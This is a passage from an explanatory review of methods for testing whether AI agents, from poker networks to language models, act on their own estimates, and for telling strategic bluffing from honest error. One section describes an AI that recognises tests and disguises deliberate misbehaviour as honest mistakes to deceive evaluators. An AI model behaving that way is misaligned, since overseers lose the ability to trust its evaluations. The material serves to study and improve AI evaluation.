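Okcu and colleagues measured such failures across 3,194 decisions. They used probes to decode the model's estimate of its own position and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The "belief-action gap" is the value the model lost by not choosing the best action according to these two estimates. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

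A more precise decoded estimate does not explain the improvement, because probes identified the model's exact location in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards. Reasoning seems instead to have helped the model act consistently with what it knew. But the measure depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 45.2% of held-out actions after reasoning, with four actions to choose from. Mistakes in those values, rather than the model's behavior, could account for part of the remaining gap.

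Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model committed to an action in writing, and its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). An estimate that appears late in the reasoning may therefore come after the choice it seems to explain. Changes in the model's reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action.

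The text still affected what the model did. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the forced action followed the inserted text. The changes they tried to the network's internal activity had limited effect. Sobotka and colleagues also found that estimates written in the prompt influenced actions more than estimates inside the network.

Asking agents for their estimates can also affect how they play. Joshi's models gave their probabilities and moves in the same reply, so thinking about the probabilities may have changed the move. Karpov (2026) avoids this in *MafiaScope*, a tool for the game Mafia, in which players with secret roles argue and vote as in Werewolf. As Joshi describes it, the tool copies an agent's context after each public statement and questions the copy about the other players' roles. The answers never enter the game, so they cannot influence later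 play or reveal anything to the other agents. Karpov compares the answers with the true roles and with the agent's later votes.

Questioning an agent in private removes an obvious reason to lie, but its answers are still noisy. Unchanged copies flipped their answers 34.8% of the time when asked again, so a single answer that conflicts with a vote is weak evidence that the agent ignored its belief. The experimenter can question many copies of the agent with the same context and compare the vote with the distribution of their answers.

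### Why the findings differ

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models usually act on their estimates, while Sobotka and colleagues found large failures to do so. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, also report that models often contradict their stated confidence when they bet on prediction markets, decide whether to use a tool, and respond to users who challenge their answers.

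Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models tested. Sobotka and colleagues found their largest gaps in open models that had to answer in a single line. When they tested GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, without extended reasoning, acting on its stated estimates would have increased its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Smolin and Wilder also found closer agreement between estimates and actions in stronger models, as did Yamin and colleagues.

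Whether a model acts on its estimates also depends on the task. When Sobotka and colleagues added a third action, the share of games in which GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by following its own estimates rose from 8.5% to 28.1%. The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study mostly had two options and depended on one uncertain fact. A poker player may have to choose among several bet sizes while considering the opponent's cards, the likely reply and later rounds. A model that acts on its estimates in simple decisions may not do so in poker.

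Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's decisions were predictable from its beliefs, while Sobotka and colleagues measured how much the decisions earned. An agent can act predictably on its estimates and still use them badly. For example, if an agent bets its Jack whenever it thinks the calling rate is below 0.9 and checks otherwise, anyone who knows its estimate can predict its action perfectly. But at a calling rate of 0.8, it loses 0.4 more per hand than it would by checking.

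## When can the tests give the wrong answer?

Suppose an agent holding a Jack bets a third of the time in the ordinary card game but only a tenth of the time when the opponent cannot fold. An agent that bluffs to make its opponent fold would behave this way, but so might an agent confused by the new rule. The experimenter has to rule out confusion, and several other explanations, before calling the agent a bluffer.

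### Confusion in an unfamiliar game

Changing the game is most likely to confuse a frozen policy, which cannot learn the new rules. Suppose a network's input includes an entry that is 1 if the opponent may fold and 0 otherwise. In training the entry was always 1, so the network could use it as a constant in calculations unrelated to folding. When the experimenter sets it to 0, those calculations change too, and the network may bet Jacks more or less often for reasons that have nothing to do with folding.

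The experimenter can measure this effect by making a second change that is about as unfamiliar but gives the agent no reason to play differently. For example, a sensible opponent never folds a King, so forbidding the opponent to fold a King changes nothing, while forbidding it to fold any card removes every chance of a successful bluff. The experimenter can present the two rules in nearly the same way. Suppose the agent bets 33% of its Jacks under the original rules, 25% when the opponent can't fold a King, and 10% when the opponent can't fold at all. Confusion may explain the fall from 33% to 25%, and the remaining 15 points are evidence that the agent relied on folds.

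The agent's play with its other cards provides further evidence. Betting a King is at least as good as checking it in every version of the game, so an agent that starts checking its Kings has probably lost track of the rules.

It is hard to tell when two changes are equally unfamiliar to the agent. The number of altered words or input entries is a poor guide, because a network can be very sensitive to a small change. For example, Andrews and Sarkar found that a remark about a phone battery made a language model's probabilities less consistent. The experimenter can try several harmless changes and report the range of their effects, but the full rule may still confuse the agent in a way that none of the harmless changes does.

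### Chance

Bluffs are random by design, so an experimenter can easily mistake luck for a change in play. An agent that bets one Jack in three will check five Jacks in a row about 13% of the time. To tell a betting rate of p₁ from a rate of p₂, the experimenter needs about n Jacks in each version of the game, where

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With the constant 7.85, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 1/3 from 1/4 takes about 460 Jacks in each version of the game, and distinguishing 1/3 from 1/10 takes about 45. Distinguishing the 25% rate under the harmless rule from the 10% rate under the full rule takes about 97.

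A sample that is large enough to detect a big change may miss a small one. With 45 Jacks in each version, the experimenter would detect a fall in the rate from 1/3 to 1/4 only about 14% of the time, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence of a fixed habit. Even if the rate has not changed at all, the experimenter needs about 380 Jacks in each version to show that any change is smaller than 10 percentage points.

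Running several tests also increases the risk of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result when nothing has changed. Using a 1% level for each test reduces this to about 5%, but telling 1/3 from 1/4 then takes about 690 Jacks in each version instead of 460.

The experimenter can often avoid such large samples. Many networks, including DeepNash, output the probability of each action, so the experimenter can read the betting rate directly. With people or a closed program, the experimenter can choose conditions in which an accurate player would never mix its actions. Such a player bets every Jack at a calling rate of 0.50 and none against an opponent that always calls. If the player being tested bets five Jacks out of five in the first condition and none out of five in the second, the difference is significant (p = 0.008).

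These calculations treat the hands as independent. An agent that learns during the test may play its four-hundredth Jack differently from its first, so the experimenter should use fresh copies of the agent where possible. Thousands of hands from one network are also weak evidence about other networks trained the same way. To draw conclusions about a training method, the experimenter has to repeat the training, as Murgoci and colleagues did eight times.

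### A taste for betting

A player may bet weak hands because it values betting itself. Suppose it judges its cards and its opponent correctly but values the act of betting at 0.25 chips. With a Jack, it values a bet at 1 − 3c + 0.25 and a check at −1, so it stops betting when the calling rate c reaches (2 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75. The player that gives its Jack a 25% chance of winning and the player that undercounts calls also stop at 0.75, so varying the calling rate cannot distinguish the three players.

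A program's tendency to bet can come from its reward. If developers added a small reward for each bet, much as Aitchison and colleagues rewarded their red players for misleading actions, a poker program could learn to make bets that lose chips even when its estimates are accurate.

Raising the stakes can reveal a taste for betting. If the ante and the bet are both ten times as large, the player that enjoys betting stops at (20 + 0.25)/30 = 0.675, because its pleasure is now small compared with the chips. The two mistaken players still stop at 0.75, as long as their errors do not depend on the stakes. The table adds two tests that tell the two mistaken players apart.

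| Test | Overrates the Jack (q = 0.25) | Undercounts calls (by 8/9) | Enjoys betting (0.25 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching point, normal stakes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Switching point, tenfold stakes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Random device with an announced calling rate of 0.70 | Bets | Checks | Bets |
| Ticket on the showdown, price 0.10 | Buys | Refuses | Refuses |

The last column assumes that the pleasure is worth 0.25 chips at any stakes and comes only from betting a hand. If the pleasure grew in proportion to the stakes, the player would stop at 0.75 in both games. If the player enjoyed every kind of gamble, it would also buy the worthless ticket and seem to overrate its Jack. One can always invent a preference that explains the results.

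### Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe an agent as a reward, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes, including its false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy.

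For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Four different explanations therefore fit every hand played by a player that bluffs well. The player might want chips and judge its chances accurately, want nothing and act from habit, want only to perform exactly the actions it performs, or want to lose chips and always choose the worst action for losing them.

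Testing the agent in more games does not solve the problem. Each changed game shows the observer more of the policy, but the theorem applies even to an observer who knows the whole policy.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not reveal what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it can hardly be much shorter than a description of the policy. The explanation from habit is almost that short, because it adds only an instruction to ignore the reward. A realistic account of an agent's goals and biases is likely to be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little length, so the player that wants to lose chips is about as simple to describe as the one that wants to win them. These claims are only semi-formal, because the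 length of a description depends on the programming language.

Behaviour alone is therefore not enough, and the observer also needs assumptions about the agent's goals or errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". The developers of a game-playing program have an advantage because they wrote its reward. If they assume that the program is trying to win chips, they can dismiss the explanation that it is trying to lose them. The assumption that a program pursues its reward can still be wrong, as it would be for the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin.

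Even if the observer knows the goal, an error could lie in the estimate or in the rule that turns the estimate into an action. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives the example of a venture with a 35% chance of success. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and requires at least 50% will go ahead, and so will someone who correctly believes it is 35% and requires at least 30%. They make the same choice, although only the first has a distorted estimate.

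Pinker argues that a well-designed system would adjust the rule and leave the estimate accurate, because other decisions may use the same estimate. Someone who tends to dress too warmly could set their thermometer to read five degrees too high. They would then dress correctly, but on a freezing night they would leave their potted plants outside to die.

Experimenters can assume that an agent relies on one estimate for several decisions. A player that overrates its Jack should bet it too often, pay too much for a ticket on the showdown, and call with it too readily when playing in the other seat. A player with a faulty betting rule should make only the first mistake. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, since an agent may use one estimate to play and another to price tickets.

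### Errors that help to persuade others

A distorted estimate can have a strategic origin. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a falsehood shows none of the signs that could give away a conscious liar, avoids the mental effort of lying, and may face less punishment if others discover the falsehood.

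Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested part of this theory. In their main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn 15 euros by persuading other participants in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well. Before any meeting, everyone privately estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two of their group. The experimenters paid for these estimates under a rule that made honest answers earn the most on average, and promised not to show them to other participants.

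People who expected to persuade others estimated 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest (p = 0.049). This difference is no longer statistically significant if one person in the comparison group, who estimated 5%, is left out. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4% (p = 0.006).

Accurate estimates would again have averaged about 50%, so people who expected to persuade others overestimated themselves by about 12 points in the first experiment and 11 in the second. Because the comparison group also overestimated itself, expecting to persuade others accounts for about 4 of the 12 points and 6 of the 11.

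Because these people gave their inflated estimates in private, the hidden-action test would classify this part of the error as an honest mistake. This is correct at the time of the estimate, because a player that sincerely overrates its Jack is not bluffing, even if it came to overrate the Jack because confident bets make opponents fold. But it would be wrong to conclude that the error had nothing to do with influencing anyone.

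Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also report that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance and looked for information in a way that favoured good news. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debating competitions that assign speakers to a side at random. The speakers became more convinced of the factual claims that supported their side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted when the researchers multiplied the payment for accuracy by ten. Paying people more for accurate estimates may therefore not remove the distortion.

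*Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011) argues against von Hippel and Trivers that people who believe their own stories are not lying, so self-deception cannot make them better liars. It also objects that the theory treats people as good lie detectors, which existing research contradicts. If listeners rarely notice lies, liars have less to gain from believing their own stories.

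Schwardmann and van der Weele's results partly answer the second objection. They gave participants noisy feedback on their test scores before the meetings, which made some people more confident by chance. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the listeners' estimates by about 0.32 points. Most of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the probability each person stated aloud, so confidence seems to have helped in other ways too. This shows that confidence persuades, but not that it does so by hiding signs of lying. The researchers also trained some listeners to detect lies, but the random feedback there happened to match people's true performance too closely for a clear result.

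Pinker accepts the theory for cases where there is someone to deceive, but he counts people as self-deceivers only if they hold an accurate estimate as well as the false one. The experiments measured only the estimate that people reported. In a neural network, researchers could use a probe to look for a second, more accurate estimate.

A poker network has no face or voice to give it away, so von Hippel and Trivers's argument gives little reason to expect self-deception in it. The argument might apply to a language model trained against opponents that can read its reasoning. Developers could check by training one group of agents in a game where bets can win folds and another in a game where they cannot, then measuring how highly each group values a Jack. In the ordinary game, a fold ends the hand without a showdown, so agents that win folds see fewer results and might misjudge their cards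 because they have less information. The dealer could give both groups the same information by revealing both cards after every hand. Even then, the comparison would measure only the average effect of being able to win folds, not how much of one agent's error is strategic.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out that a system trying to deceive its evaluators might prefer misbehaviour that could pass for an honest mistake. Such a poker agent could keep betting its Jacks when folding is impossible, so that its earlier bluffs look like misjudgements. Dealing more hands would not expose it. In one of their examples, an evaluator gives a system a 50% chance of being misaligned and expects a misaligned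 system to misbehave on 1% of tasks. If the system passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000, but only if it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Kovařík and colleagues recommend analysing the evaluation as a game between the evaluator and the system, in which a well-designed test looks the same to the system as ordinary use. Tests for bluffing cannot fully meet this standard, because they change the rules of a game that the agent has to understand. The experimenter can make them harder to recognise by including many rule changes in the agent's ordinary play, most of them unrelated to bluffing.

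### Recovering probabilities from choices between goals

Under stronger assumptions, an observer can work out probabilities from an agent's choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue a wide range of goals on request. The method is to give the agent a goal with two alternatives and observe which one it attempts.

In the card game, the observer could ask the agent either to press a left button and then have at most 60 of its next 100 bets with a Jack called, or to press a right button and then have more than 60 called. The agent can't control the opponent, so it should choose the more likely outcome. If it knows that the calling rate is 2/3, it presses the right button. The observer repeats the request with higher numbers until the agent switches to the left button, at around 67, and concludes that the calling rate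 is about 0.67. This resembles raising the price of a ticket until the agent refuses it, but requires no money.

The accuracy of the method depends on how competent the agent is. Let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving a goal is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let n be the number of steps in the longest goals that it can pursue this well. If p is the true probability of an outcome, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

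√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The goals in the example have 201 steps, consisting of the button, 100 bets and 100 replies. With a failure rate of 10%, an estimate of a true calling rate of 2/3 would be off by at most 5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to distinguish 2/3 from 0.75.

The method requires goals that take many steps to reach. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only the immediate results of its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities. Ticket prices avoid this limit because the agent must weigh a probability against an amount of money.

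The guarantee requires the failure rate to apply to every goal the method uses, but the method can still work when this condition isn't met. Richens and colleagues tested it in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

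The theorem assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the current state in full, and faces probabilities that never change. Repeated hands against a scripted caller meet these conditions. The bettor acts only once per hand and new cards follow, so the opponent's hidden card can be treated as part of the chance of a call. In a longer poker hand, the hidden card affects several decisions, so the agent no longer sees the full state. An opponent that learns changes its calling rate, so the theorem covers only opponents whose strategy is fixed. The theorem also requires an agent that will pursue any goal it is given, and a network trained only to win chips cannot do this.

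Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy, whereas a player that bluffs at the equilibrium rate chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to partially observed environments. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent could achieve a rate of one half by tossing a coin between the two buttons, and its choices would then reveal nothing. In the card game example, the maximum error rises from 5 to about 7.5 points. The environment's probabilities must still stay constant.

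Even so, the theorem is of limited use for finding mistaken estimates, because it assumes that the agent succeeds, and it recovers the true probability rather than the agent's estimate. Suppose an agent believes that the calling rate is 0.5 when it is really 2/3. When asked to choose between at most 60 calls and more than 60, it presses the left button and fails about 90% of the time, so the guarantee is no longer useful.

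Richens and colleagues describe a variant that fits this case better. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is correct, and the same method then recovers the model. The agent that believes the calling rate is 0.5 would switch buttons at around 50 and reveal its mistake. But the observer has to assume that the agent has such a model, acts consistently with it and pursues the stated goal. The language models that Sobotka and colleagues tested often did not act on their estimates, and the test would also give a misleading answer for an agent that simply preferred the left button.

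### Predicting choices in a changed game

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict about an agent's choices in a new environment after watching it in another. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will earn the most. They also assume that the observer can measure what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The observer then tries to rule out choices in the new environment.

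Often the observer can't rule out any of the agent's possible choices. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. It then receives patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two causal models can match all the earlier data but lead to different recommendations for these patients. Since the observer doesn't know which model the AI uses, they can't rule out either treatment.

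The same reasoning applies when an experimenter removes folding from the card game. Suppose the agent's opponent used to call two bets in three. The agent's Jack lost 2 whenever the opponent called, but the agent never learned how a call would have turned out in the hands where the opponent folded. Its model could match all these results and still imply that the Jack would have won 2 in every hand that ended in a fold. The agent would then expect 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 2 = −2/3 from a bet when folding is impossible, which is better than the −1 from a check. An observer who assumes only that the model matches past results can't rule out that the agent will bet, unless the opponent used to call more than three bets in four.

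The problem is solved if we also assume the agent knows that the same card wins whether or not anyone has bet. The agent can then also use its lost showdowns after checks to work out the result of a call, so the observer can predict that it will check. Bellot and colleagues similarly show that making assumptions about causes or watching the agent in several environments can improve predictions.

They also show that if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice. An experimenter who changes the opponent should therefore announce the new calling rate or let the agent observe it. They show too that the observer cannot predict anything without some assumption about how the agent's real goal relates to the measured one. A taste for betting creates this problem.

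The medical example has no opponent. The theory could treat an opponent with a fixed strategy as one more cause of what happens, but the results do not cover an opponent that reasons about the agent. The main results also assume that the agent's beliefs about the original environment are accurate. Bellot and colleagues allow for small errors in these beliefs, but their predictions are then less precise.

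### Testing the tests on known agents

Experimenters can measure how often their tests are wrong by trying them on agents whose reasons for betting are known. One person could write card-playing programs that estimate accurately, overrate the Jack, undercount calls, follow a fixed habit or place extra value on betting itself, and someone else could run the tests without knowing which program was which. The number of programs matters as much as the number of hands, because even if the tests classified all of 20 programs correctly, their true error rate could be as high as 14%.

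The poker program that Hennes and colleagues published is a harder case, because it bluffs strategically and also overrates its hand when a selective opponent calls. A good set of tests should detect both. Anyone can check the result against the program's code.

Planting an error in a neural network is less reliable. Developers could let the Jack win a quarter of its showdowns during training, or report one call in nine to the network as a fold. They would know the error in the training data but still have to find out whether the network had learned it as an estimate or as a habit.
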